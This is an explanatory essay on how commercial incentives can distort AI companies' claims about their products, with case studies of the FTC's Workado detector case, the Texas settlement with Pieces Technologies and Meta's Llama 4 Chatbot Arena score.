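# Do commercial incentives distort what AI companies say about the safety and quality of their products?

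## Why a company's stated reasons need checking, and how to check them

The companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) also publish much of what the public knows about it. They report test scores, describe risks and explain why they released or changed a model. Customers, investors and legislators act on these explanations, and the companies gain or lose money as a result.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and let only a limited set of partners use it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) said the main reason was that the model could find and exploit software flaws well enough to help attackers. (A system card, or model card, is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards.) Ben Thompson, a business analyst, agreed that the security problem was real, but in Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity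 Cost of Compute* he added a second reason, that Anthropic was already short of computing power and a wide release would have made the shortage worse. Lee (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* that Anthropic said safety alone had motivated the restriction.

Both reasons can be true at once. A firm that sells smoke alarms profits from saying that house fires kill people, and house fires do kill people. All AI companies have commercial motives, so the question is whether those motives produce distortion, meaning a gap between what a public claim leads people to believe and what the evidence supports.

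Lying is not the main concern, because a sincere speaker can mislead as much as a cynical one and is harder to catch. People who believe in their product tend to ask fewer hard questions about results that favour it. In a later Stratechery essay, *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, Thompson argued that Anthropic's leaders believe what they say about safety, and that the resulting policies still keep turning out to be good for business. If he is right, proving that the leaders are sincere would do little to settle whether commercial incentives distort what they say.

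### What the companies stand to gain or lose

The first incentive is sales. Anthropic reported revenue of $17.0 billion for the third quarter of 2026, more than twelve times the figure a year earlier, and more than 11,900 customers worth at least $100,000 each over twelve months. Customers of that size want to know whether the model works and whether it will cause a scandal, so capability and safety are both selling points. Warning that a model would be dangerous in a hacker's hands can also help sell it, because the warning implies that the model is very capable.

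Investors want to hear different things from a company than its other audiences do. Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, after an offering that raised $81.3 billion, the largest in history. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) put the company's value at more than $2 trillion for part of that day. A few weeks earlier, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the industry closely, argued in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the prospectus plays down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to pay for safety, so that Anthropic sounds as much as possible like a normal business. This is one commentator's reading, but it means that the same company can have reason to stress danger to one audience and soften it for another. Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation is a legal counterweight. Its *Amendment No. 3 to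 Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out a duty to balance stockholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects, though the company has a good deal of room in deciding how to do so.

Meta released a new model, Muse Spark, in the same week that Anthropic announced Mythos. Such competition gives a company reason to publish a better score than its rival's, and to publish it soon, which leaves less time for testing. Rivals also supply much of the criticism. Ghaffary reports in *OpenAI tells investors it has computing advantage over Anthropic* that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, wrote to its investors that week and cited Thompson's suggestion about computing power. OpenAI put its own capacity for 2025 at 1.9 gigawatts and estimated Anthropic's at 1.4. At the time, it was defending its own very expensive building programme.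 The Decoder reported on an OpenAI sales memo that went further and accused Anthropic of building its story on fear. The suspicion about Mythos may still be correct, but the rivals spreading it had commercial motives too.

Outsiders rarely see when an AI company is short of computing power. A chip that serves one customer cannot serve another, which economists call an opportunity cost. According to Stratechery, Microsoft's finance chief told investors that growth at Azure, its cloud business, would have passed 40% if Azure had received all the graphics chips that came online over two quarters. Microsoft had used many of them for its own products and research. Flat-rate subscriptions make the problem worse. Stratechery cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that a $200 plan buys $8,000 worth of Claude usage. A company short of chips therefore has reasons to limit a model, raise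 its price or serve a cheaper one, and few reasons to announce the shortage, because competitors would quote the announcement to customers. Holding a model back also protects prices by preventing competitors from training a cheaper model on its outputs, a technique called distillation.

Regulation can create opposing incentives, since a company may want to head off new rules or may want rules that its competitors would find harder to meet. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said in Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* that organisations rarely suffer commercially from predicting calamity. Something close to a counterexample occurred two months later, when the US government, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two newest models. To comply, the company had to switch both off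 for every customer. Anthropic replied that the flaws at issue were minor and that other public models could find them too. Its earlier warnings about what such models can do probably did not help it make that argument.

Legal liability is the last of these pressures. A company that warns customers about a defect can cite the warning in its defence if one of them sues, but the warning is also written evidence that the company knew about the defect. This gives companies a reason to publish broad warnings rather than specific findings. American advertising law also requires a company to have evidence for a factual claim before making it (the duty of substantiation).

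Since these incentives point in different directions, a reader cannot simply subtract a fixed amount from everything a company says.

### Why buyers cannot easily check for themselves

Buyers learn much less about a language model's quality from using it than they would about a kettle's. The model usually runs on the company's machines, the company can change it without changing its name, and the same question can produce different answers on different days. Economists call a product a "credence good" if buyers cannot judge its quality even after using it. Car repairs and medical treatment are the usual examples.

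Safety is harder to judge than quality because the failures that matter are rare. If a model gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of 10,000, a buyer who tries it 100 times has about a 1% chance of seeing this. For the buyer to be 95% confident that the true rate is no worse than one in 10,000, someone would have to read roughly 30,000 conversations and find no failures. A company that handles a million conversations a day would have about 100 such failures daily, so it can learn things about its product that customers can't.

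Documents are supposed to close this gap. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the cards of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. It found that 99.6% of the models had a card and 75.2% had fields specific to safety. But many safety sections offered a general disclaimer, such as that the model may produce harmful content, without describing how the model was tested, what failures were seen or under what kind of attack the safeguards failed. A reader cannot reproduce such a claim or do much with it. The researchers also found no meaningful link between a model's downloads and the depth of its documentation, though the identity of the developer did predict the amount of safety vocabulary.

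Keyword counts measure only whether a model card mentions a subject, not how well anyone tested it. Still, if users rewarded careful documentation, the most popular models should have more of it, and the counts show no link with popularity. Anyone can download and test these models. Buyers of a closed model, which stays on its developer's servers, depend more on what the developer writes.

### How a claim can mislead

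Distortion takes four forms. The simplest is falsehood, such as advertising a medical evaluation the company never ran. In selective disclosure, every published figure is correct, but the company ran ten benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks used to score and compare models) and published only the four it won. Omission leaves out a fact that would change the reader's conclusion. For example, a company may report a low error rate without mentioning that its staff first removed the hardest questions. Framing presents true facts in a misleading way, as when a company that has run out of chips describes its waiting list as a careful rollout.

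A single document can show that a statement is false. Misleading framing is much harder to prove, because the sentences are all accurate and the dispute is about what readers concluded from them.

The law tolerates puffery, which is vague praise that no reasonable buyer takes as a statement of fact, such as "the world's most delightful assistant". In an English case of 1892, the maker of the Carbolic Smoke Ball argued that its promise of £100 to any user who caught influenza was mere puffery. The judges treated the promise as a commitment, partly because the advertisement included a specific detail: the company had deposited £1,000 with a bank to show it was serious. The distinction between vague praise and specific claims also applies to AI marketing. "Our safest model" sounds like puffery, but when Anthropic wrote that Mythos Preview was its best-aligned model "by essentially all available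 measures" (an aligned model is one that behaves as its developers intend), it referred to measurements that people can ask to see.

"AI washing" means overstating the part that AI plays in a product or business. The term is modeled on "greenwashing", which the environmentalist Jay Westerveld coined to describe hotels that asked guests to reuse their towels for the sake of the planet and saved money on laundry as a result. The AI Now Institute at New York University defined AI washing in 2019, and in March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission imposed its first penalties for the practice, on two investment advisers. By 2026 journalists were also using the term for employers who blamed AI for layoffs that had other causes.

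Safetywashing means making a product or company look safer than it is. The word comes from online forums where people discuss the risks of AI. A company might publicize its growing safety team but give it little power, or say "safety" when it means only that a chatbot avoids rude remarks. Other forum members fairly objected that safety is harder for outsiders to measure than a factory's emissions, because experts disagree about what makes an AI system safe. People can therefore use the accusation to attack anyone who prefers a different approach. It is credible only when the accuser can identify the company's claim and the evidence that contradicts it.

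### How much a claim is worth as evidence

A reader can use Bayes' rule to work out how much a piece of evidence should change their confidence in a claim. They multiply their initial odds on the claim by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. The result is their new odds.

Suppose a reader thinks a product is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, so the odds are 1 to 1. Suppose also that 95% of companies with safe products say their products are safe, and 90% of companies with unsafe products say the same. The company's claim then multiplies the odds by 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06, which raises the reader's belief that the product is safe from 50% to about 51%. Now suppose that 90% of safe products and 20% of unsafe ones pass an independent test. The ratio for a pass is 4.5, so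 a pass alone raises belief from 50% to about 82%. The table uses the same invented figures to show how belief changes when a company doesn't call its product safe or a product fails the test.

| Evidence | Probability if safe | Probability if unsafe | Likelihood ratio | Belief that the product is safe, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company says the product is safe | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 51% |
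| Company does not say so | 5% | 10% | 0.5 | 33% |
| Product passes the independent test | 90% | 20% | 4.5 | 82% |
| Product fails the independent test | 10% | 80% | 0.125 | 11% |

When nearly every company makes a claim, hearing it from one of them is almost no evidence that it is true, and a company's silence is stronger evidence against it. The reader's initial confidence also matters. Someone who was 20% confident in the claim would be only about 53% confident after the product passed the test.

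A strong commercial motive raises the share of companies that would make the claim even if it were false, which pushes the ratio down towards 1. At 1, the claim gives the reader no reason to change their belief. The motive alone is also no reason to believe the opposite. "They would say that anyway" is a reason to look for other evidence, though people often treat it as a refutation.

A statement against a company's own interest can be stronger evidence than a self-serving one. Suppose that 20% of companies whose product has a certain defect admit it, while 1% of companies without the defect report one by mistake. An admission is then 20 times as likely from a company with the defect, and it raises the probability of the defect from 50% to about 95%. But it is hard to know whether a disclosure is really against the company's interest. Withholding a model gives up revenue, but it may also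 earn the company a reputation for responsibility or save chips.

### The best-measured precedent: drug trials

Nobody has measured how much a developer's interest changes its published results across the AI industry, but researchers have made such measurements in medicine. In 2017, Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues published *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review for Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence. They gathered 75 papers that each compared industry-sponsored drug or device studies with studies that had other funding. Together, those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

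Industry-sponsored studies found the product effective more often than independent studies did. The risk ratio was 1.27 (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37, from 25 papers), so if 60 of every 100 independent studies found a product effective, about 76 of every 100 sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies also reached favourable overall conclusions more often (risk ratio 1.34, 95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.51, from 29 papers), and their conclusions agreed with their own results less often (risk ratio 0.83). Only four papers covered harms, too few to show whether sponsorship affected those findings.

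The reviewers then checked whether poor methods explained the difference. They compared how researchers assigned patients to groups, whether they lost track of participants, and whether they dropped planned outcomes from the report. Sponsored studies did no worse on any of these, and did better on blinding, which means keeping patients or researchers from knowing who receives which treatment. Cochrane concluded that an industry bias exists which standard quality checks do not explain. A study can pass every check and still favor the sponsor, because much of the bias enters earlier, in the choice of question and design, or later, in the wording. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists ways this can happen, and quotes the review's senior author, Lisa Bero, calling the evidence "definitive". In the review itself, she and her colleagues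 graded the evidence more cautiously, as moderate quality for the finding on effectiveness and low quality for the finding on conclusions. Part of the gap could also have an innocent cause, for instance if companies pay mainly for trials of drugs that already look promising.

Later evidence shows the same pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 trials with some industry funding. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of the trials funded by industry alone and in 80% of those with mixed funding. But the pattern has at least one exception. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* pooled animal experiments on statins, a class of cholesterol drugs, and found larger estimated benefits in the studies without industry sponsorship. The industry-sponsored studies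 still favoured the drug more often in their written conclusions (18 of 19, against 21 of 28), though the difference could be due to chance. One plausible explanation is that a company deciding whether to pay for human trials needs to know how well its drug works. If so, commercial interest can improve the measurements a company makes for its own use while biasing what it tells others.

Like drug makers, AI developers often choose the test, the competitor to compare with and the results to publish. AI also lacks much of what keeps drug trials in check. Most trial reports declare who paid, and trials of one drug class are often alike enough to pool, whereas AI developers mostly choose their own formats. The bias in AI could therefore be larger than in medicine. But outsiders can rerun many AI benchmarks within hours once a model is on sale, which is impossible with a drug trial. The direction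 of the bias is also less certain, because a drug maker wants its product to look effective and harmless, while an AI company sometimes gains by making its product look dangerous. The Cochrane review is a good reason to expect some distortion in AI, and to doubt that a tidy method rules it out, but its figure of 1.27 applies to medicine and not to system cards.

### Five tests

The following questions help to judge a particular claim.

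1. Would the company say this if it were false? If it would, the claim carries a likelihood ratio near 1 and the reader needs something else. An admission that costs the company customers or invites a lawsuit scores much better.

2. Do independent measurements agree? An independent test is one that somebody outside the company's control designs, runs and publishes. An outside laboratory that the company selects and pays, and whose report it can hold back, meets only part of that description. The measurement also has to address the claim at issue: a high score for coding says nothing about medical safety.

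3. Is the thing tested the thing sold? A company may test a model with extra computing time, a special prompt or a human checking the answers, and then sell it without them. It may also replace the model later and keep the old figures on the website.

4. Do internal records match? Emails, test logs and drafts show what a company believed before it had an audience. They usually come out through lawsuits, regulators or leaks. A postmortem, the report engineers write after something has gone wrong in a service, can serve the same purpose when it gives dates and numbers. For most claims no such record is public, and then the lack of a contradiction means very little.

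5. Does the company's conduct fit the stated reason better than the commercial one? It helps to write down what each reason predicts before looking. If a company withholds a model because of danger, it should widen access as its safeguards improve, and choose early users for their role in defence. If the reason is a shortage of chips, access should widen when new chips arrive, and the customers who pay most should get in first. Safeguards and chips may well arrive in the same month, in which case the timing fits both reasons and favours neither.

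## Accuracy figures tested by regulators: Workado and Pieces Technologies

An accuracy figure is easier to check than most company claims because it implies that somebody ran a test and kept the results. US regulators have questioned the figures of two companies that sold AI products. Workado sold software meant to recognise machine-written text, but its advertised figure came from a different kind of text than its customers submitted. Pieces Technologies sold hospitals software that summarises patient records, and there is not enough public evidence to determine whether its figure was wrong.

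### Workado's 98%

Workado, an Arizona company formerly called Content at Scale AI, marketed its AI Content Detector mainly to advertisers, marketers, students and other writers. Casual use was free, and from September 2023 to August 2024 heavy users could pay $49 a month. On its website, the company claimed 98% accuracy, and in places 98.3%, for text from ChatGPT, Claude and other systems, and said it had trained the detector on blog posts, essays and Wikipedia entries. The same page recommended Workado's paraphrasing tool as the fix for a bad result, which gave the company another opportunity to make a sale.

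The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising in the US, investigated Workado. According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, the company's detector used a free model that Workado had not built or trained. Norwegian undergraduates had made it to spot machine-written academic text. In *Machine-generated text-detection by fine-tuning of language models*, Sivesind and Winje explain that they further trained an existing language model, RoBERTa, on 20,000 research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. On abstracts outside the training data, the model classified 98.2% correctly and caught 99.7% of the machine-written ones.

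The students had also posted results for non-academic writing, where the model's best overall accuracy was 74.5% and it caught only 53.2% of the machine-written passages. The FTC said Workado ran no tests of its own and relied on the academic result alone.

Such a large drop is common when a model is used on text unlike its training data. A detector of this kind is trained on examples of human and machine writing, and it can use any regularity that separates the two. In research abstracts, that could be the way ChatGPT introduces a finding, or the absence of the occasional abbreviations and bare figures that scientists include. A sales page contains few of these clues, so the score means little there. Testing on new abstracts does not expose the problem, because they share the regularities of the old ones. The students trained another detector on Wikipedia introductions, and it scored 99.8%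 on the same kind of text. Workado also advertised its detector for text from Claude, Bard and GPT-4, although the machine-written training examples came only from ChatGPT.

FTC officials also simplified the result. CyberScoop's *Workado settles with FTC over allegations it inflated its AI detectors' capabilities* quotes Chris Mufarrige, head of the agency's consumer protection bureau, as saying that the product "did no better than a coin toss". The complaint makes that comparison only for machine-written text. A coin toss would also wrongly flag half of all human-written texts, which the detector probably did not do. If the 74.5% and the 53.2% come from the same evenly split test, it correctly cleared about 96% of the human texts, and its main fault was missing machine-written ones. That is still a serious fault in a product for people who want to know whether others will detect their use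 of AI, and it leaves Workado's 98% claim unsupported.

A good detector could have reached the 98% figure. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested four detectors on 1,992 human passages from everyday genres such as news, blogs and restaurant reviews, along with machine-written counterparts from four newer models. Pangram, a commercial product, produced almost no false positives or false negatives on medium and long passages. An open-source detector, also based on RoBERTa but trained on the output of the much older GPT-2, performed around chance in most genres. A buyer who reads "98% accurate" in two advertisements cannot tell which kind of detector each one is selling. Mufarrige made a similar point, reported in Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims*, that misleading claims make it harder for legitimate providers to reach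 customers.

Workado settled without formally admitting wrongdoing. The FTC proposed an order in April 2025, and its commissioners gave it final approval that August by a 3–0 vote. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), the order covers any product that Workado claims can detect AI-made text, images or video. Workado may make claims about how well such a product works only if they are not misleading and it already has competent and reliable evidence for them. Within a day of making a claim, it must post a description of that evidence on the product's web page. It must also keep the evidence, email its customers about the settlement, and send the FTC a compliance report after one year and in each of the next three years. With some exceptions, the order lasts 20 years.

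The email, which the FTC drafted, includes the sentence "The FTC says we didn't have proof to back up those claims." None of the proposed order's nine provisions required a payment. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive advertisement, though it can seek more than $50,000 for each later violation of an order.

### Pieces and one error in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, based in Dallas, sells hospitals software that drafts summaries of a patient's condition and treatment. A "hallucination" is a statement that the patient's record does not support, such as a mention of a drug the patient never took. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the company had generated more than 5.4 million summaries by September 2024. It advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and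 a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 per 100,000, two equal figures. About a week before the settlement became public, Pieces announced $25 million in new funding from investors that included two hospital systems.

The office of Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton investigated the figures under the state's consumer protection law. In its September 2024 announcement, the office said that at least four major Texas hospitals were feeding patient data to the software. It called the figures "likely inaccurate" and said they may have deceived hospitals, but it also said, without qualification, that Pieces had made deceptive claims and put the public interest at risk. The office did not give its own error rate.

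Pieces denied all of it in a statement to the HIPAA Journal, a trade publication on medical privacy, saying that it had reported its hallucination rate accurately and that the agreement made no mention of product safety. The journal's *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm* also reports the company's defence that its rates were based on a severity scale it had developed itself, because the industry had no common scale for errors in hospital summaries.

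The settlement was an assurance of voluntary compliance, a written promise that a Texas court has to approve. Pieces agreed to define any metric it advertises and explain how it calculates that metric. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* notes that it can instead have an outside auditor substantiate the claim. Pieces must also tell customers what data and models it used, what the product is for, and which limits or misuses could harm patients. These duties run through 2029 with periodic state monitoring, according to Rangel's *Novel Settlement Reached in Generative AI Deceptive Trade Practices Healthcare Investigation* (2024), though Pieces pointed out that the state could release it after a year. Pieces paid no penalty, although Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm over False Claims* (2024) notes that Texas law allows up to $10,000 per violation.

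The company's earlier publicity is a reason to be cautious about the figure. In August 2023 Pieces Technologies (2023) announced its first million summaries, with a hallucination rate of "<.001" in one line and a severe rate of less than 0.1% in another. Both mean less than one in 1,000. The later advertisements said less than .001%, or one in 100,000, which lowered the claimed limit from 1,000 severe errors per million summaries to 10. Someone may have added a percent sign to the earlier "<.001", or the software may have become a hundred times better. The chief executive did say in 2023 that the rate was improving rapidly.

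Pieces said in the same release that it guaranteed its rate by contract. A guarantee is better evidence than an advertisement because the company stands to lose something if the rate is wrong, but its value depends on who decides which errors are severe. The company also credited part of the low rate to human supervision. If people corrected summaries before the errors were counted, the rate reflects the work of both the software and the people checking it.

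### How a rate can shrink without any change in the notes

A company can choose which errors to count and what total to divide them by, and these choices can greatly change its reported error rate. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had doctors check 450 machine-written notes from simulated primary care consultations. Of 12,999 sentences, 191 contained hallucinations. The doctors labelled 84 of these "major", meaning they could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected.

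The table gives these counts as errors per 100,000, the unit Pieces used. It also uses two invented assumptions, that a sentence has 12 words and that a doctor who reviews the notes misses one major error in 20.

| Which errors count | Errors | Per 100,000 notes | Per 100,000 sentences | Per 100,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All hallucinations | 191 | 42,444 | 1,469 | 122 |
| Major ones | 84 | 18,667 | 646 | 54 |
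| Major ones that the reviewing doctor misses | 4.2 | 933 | 32 | 2.7 |

Every cell in the table is based on the same notes, but the highest rate is more than 15,000 times the lowest. A company could truthfully advertise "fewer than 3 serious errors per 100,000", and a hospital that took this to mean per 100,000 summaries would be badly misled. These figures cannot show that Pieces' rate was false, because they come from another vendor's software and include experimental set-ups that performed badly. In one of the better set-ups, Asgari and colleagues found a single major hallucination in 25 notes.

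Grading errors by severity makes sense because a wrong shoe size in a hospital record matters less than a wrong dose. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* found that individual errors had, on average, low potential for harm. Grading can also change which product looks best. In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, an audit of five models that gave orthodontic advice, hallucinations of any kind were seven times as common as clinically consequential errors. The models differed by 27 percentage points in their overall hallucination rates but by only 6 in their rates of consequential errors. Their ranking also changed, so a buyer needs both rates and the definitions behind them.

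If the rate is per summary, reviewers would have to read about 300,000 summaries without finding one severe error to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1 in 100,000. At five minutes each, that would take 25,000 hours. Pieces had produced enough summaries for such a test, but did not state in its 2023 announcement how many anyone had checked.

### What the law requires before a company advertises a number

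Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive practices in commerce. The FTC asks whether an advertisement's message, including what it implies or leaves out, is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. If a company aims the advertisement at a particular group, the test under the FTC's policy statement on deception is how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. The misleading point must also be material, which means likely to affect what people buy or do. An accuracy rate is easily material for a product whose whole purpose is to be accurate.

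The ban applies regardless of what the advertiser knew or intended, because it exists to protect buyers from misleading messages. The FTC also does not have to prove that anyone was injured, as Fair (2019), a lawyer at the agency, notes. The law is therefore well suited to cases where a company sincerely believes a flattering result but asks too few questions about it. In Workado's case, the FTC did not need to find out whether anyone at the company had read the students' other test scores.

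An advertiser that makes a factual claim also implies that it has grounds for the claim. Since a 1972 case about a Pfizer sunburn treatment, the FTC has required companies to have a "reasonable basis" for such claims before making them. *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test*, a law review comment on the case, stresses that an advertiser without one breaks the law even if the product works as advertised. If an advertisement mentions a particular level of proof, the company must have at least that much. Otherwise, under its substantiation policy, the FTC weighs the type of claim and product, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of testing, and the amount of evidence that experts consider reasonable. For claims about health, safety or effectiveness, the agency has generally demanded "competent and reliable scientific evidence".

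This flexibility is deliberate. *In Defense of the Pfizer Factors* (Beales, Muris and Pitofsky, 2012) argues that a regulator can err by allowing false claims or by blocking true ones, so the evidence required should depend on how much harm each mistake would do. Workado does poorly under this approach because it could have tested its detector on a few hundred marketing texts of known origin within days, and a false result could get a student accused of cheating.

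The FTC alleged that Workado's accuracy claim was "false or misleading, or was not substantiated". Lack of evidence was enough, so the agency did not have to establish how accurate the detector was. It did not challenge the claim that the product was "one of the most trusted", which courts would probably treat as puffery because nobody can say what would disprove it. But words without numbers can still make a factual claim, as California's regulators argued about the names of Tesla's driving features.

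Investors have separate protections. In the AI-washing cases of March 2024, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) fined the advisory firm Delphia $225,000 for saying that its investment models used clients' personal data when they did not, and fined Global Predictions $175,000 for claims that included being the "first regulated AI financial advisor". The SEC needed to show only negligence for those charges, but the main rule against securities fraud requires intent or recklessness. In April 2025 federal prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with raising more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases, when workers overseas allegedly did so by hand. Cases like these often depend on whether the AI existed or did the work at all, which investigators can usually establish from staff and internal records. Workado and Pieces both had working software,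 so their cases depended on measuring how accurate it was.

### What regulators did next, and what they cannot reach

The FTC has continued to bring cases over false descriptions of AI products. In August 2026 the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay a total of $930,000 for allegedly deceiving customers about an AI-powered marketing service called "Active Listening".

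In December 2025 the FTC set aside a related 2024 order against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake customer reviews, after the Trump administration told the agency to review earlier orders that might burden AI innovation. The Rytr case concerned what users might do with a tool, and the decision did not change the substantiation rule.

An FTC proposal of July 2026 would take the law of deception much further. A developer that steers a model's answers towards goals its users do not expect would probably be deceiving them. The theory is that companies market chatbots as helpful, so people expect the most accurate answer available. Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly* reports that this could cover changes a company makes to comply with state laws, including Colorado's. Keith Fentonmiller objected in Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026)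 that the FTC had not identified one false advertisement or one deceived consumer. Noble and Tsukayama (2026) argued in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth. The proposal also lacks what made the Workado case strong, a specific claim that could be tested.

Most public statements about AI safety are too vague for a regulator to test. If a company says that it built a model "with safety at its core", a regulator has no figure to check and no obvious test to request. Requiring companies to substantiate their claims may encourage this vagueness, because a company that publishes a precise failure rate takes on a legal risk that a vaguer competitor avoids. California now bans large developers from making false statements about catastrophic risk, but enforcing the ban still requires a statement specific enough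 to disprove.

Regulators also depend on somebody having measured the right thing. The FTC could quote the students' unflattering results because the students had published them online. Checking Pieces' rate required confidential patient records, doctors to read them and an agreed definition of "severe". A frontier developer's claim about rare failures in private conversations is similarly hard to check.

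Enforcement was slow even in this easy case. Workado's accuracy claim stayed on its website from about November 2022 to June 2024, and the final order came 14 months later. The order binds only Workado, and the FTC has to find the next case itself.

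## Benchmark scores: Llama 4 and the Chatbot Arena leaderboard

Most of the numbers in a model's launch announcement are benchmark scores, and outsiders can check many of them quickly. In April 2025, outsiders established within a week that Meta had advertised its new Llama 4 Maverick model with a different version's score. That version had ranked second on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, while the one Meta released ranked 32nd.

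### How Chatbot Arena ranks models

The leaderboard was Chatbot Arena, a website that began at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023 and is run by a group called LMArena. A visitor types any question, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie. Anonymity keeps the company's name from swaying the vote, and because visitors write their own questions, a developer cannot simply train a model on a fixed list of answers. The site became so influential that Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, wrote that people were judging billions of dollars of investment by its scores.

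Counting wins would be unfair to a model that happened to meet strong opponents. The Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method also used for ranking players in sports and games. It gives each model *i* a positive strength π*ᵢ* and assumes that

P(*i* beats *j*) = π*ᵢ* / (π*ᵢ* + π*ⱼ*).

Software finds the model strengths that best fit all the recorded votes and converts them to points on a scale like chess's Elo ratings. A lead of 400 points means ten times the strength. A model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64% of their contests, and one with a 20-point lead about 53%. Adjacent models on the leaderboard are often only a few points apart, so a model can climb several places by winning slightly more often.

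### The Maverick that Meta advertised and the one it released

Meta released two Llama 4 models on April 5, 2025, the smaller Scout and the mid-sized Maverick, free to download. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) credited Maverick with a "best-in-class performance to cost ratio" and, in the same sentence, cited "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". That score put the experimental version just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4o. According to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025), researchers who read the fine print found that the version Meta sent to the Arena had been "optimized for conversationality".

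LMArena then added the downloadable version. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that it ranked 32nd on April 12. It ranked 35th when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, later that month.

LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests. Its answers were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. With style control, the site's statistical correction for length and formatting, the experimental version fell from second to fifth. So length and formatting explain only part of its success. The rest may come from a friendlier tone that the correction does not capture, or the experimental version may have been better at conversation.

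The released model was decent. The Decoder pointed out that the score differences between models were often marginal, and that the older Qwen 2.5 ranked above two of Anthropic's widely used models. In *Llama 4 Maverick*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, places the released version 15th of 101 models at the time on an index that combines many benchmarks. That is respectable for a free model, but well short of second place.

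Meta's spokesperson told The Verge that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants" and that this one also performed well on LMArena. She did not say why the announcement used that variant's score. Meta had not broken an explicit rule, but LMArena said that the company's reading of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that it should have made the customisation clearer. LMArena also said it would update its policies. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led generative AI at Meta, denied a separate rumour that the company had trained Llama 4 on benchmark questions, and nobody has published evidence that it had. He attributed the uneven quality that users reported to services that had not yet set the model up properly.

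In *Mark Zuckerberg — AI will write most Meta code in 18 months*, an interview Patel published with a transcript, Zuckerberg said it had been "relatively easy" for his team to tune a version of Maverick that could be "way at the top". He said the released version had no such tuning, and that optimising too hard for leaderboards had led Meta astray in the past. This confirms that the two versions differed by design. It also gave him an excuse for the released version's low rank, and he did not mention that Meta had used the tuned version's high rank in its launch.

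Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, went further in January 2026. He told the Financial Times that the team had raised its scores by running different versions of the model on different tests. Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* quotes him from that interview as saying "Results were fudged a little bit." LeCun was leaving to run a company built on a rival approach, and The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* notes that he had played almost no part in Meta's language models since the first Llama. Meta's own announcement supports his claim about the Arena score, but the claim about the other benchmarks rests on his word alone. He also said that Zuckerberg lost confidence in everyone involved and sidelined the whole generative AI organisation. This suggests that Zuckerberg thought something had gone badly wrong, although the model's poor reception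 alone might have led him to react that way.

Meta had a clear motive to promote the score. The Verge cites a report that Meta had postponed the launch several times because the model missed internal expectations, and second place on the best-known leaderboard would have answered any doubts. Meta did write the word "experimental", so its claim was misleading but not false. The "performance to cost ratio" was the misleading part, because such a ratio makes sense only if both figures describe the same product, and the performance figure came from a version that no customer could run. Simon Willison, the developer quoted earlier, told The Verge that the high ranking had impressed him and that he was kicking himself for not reading the small print.

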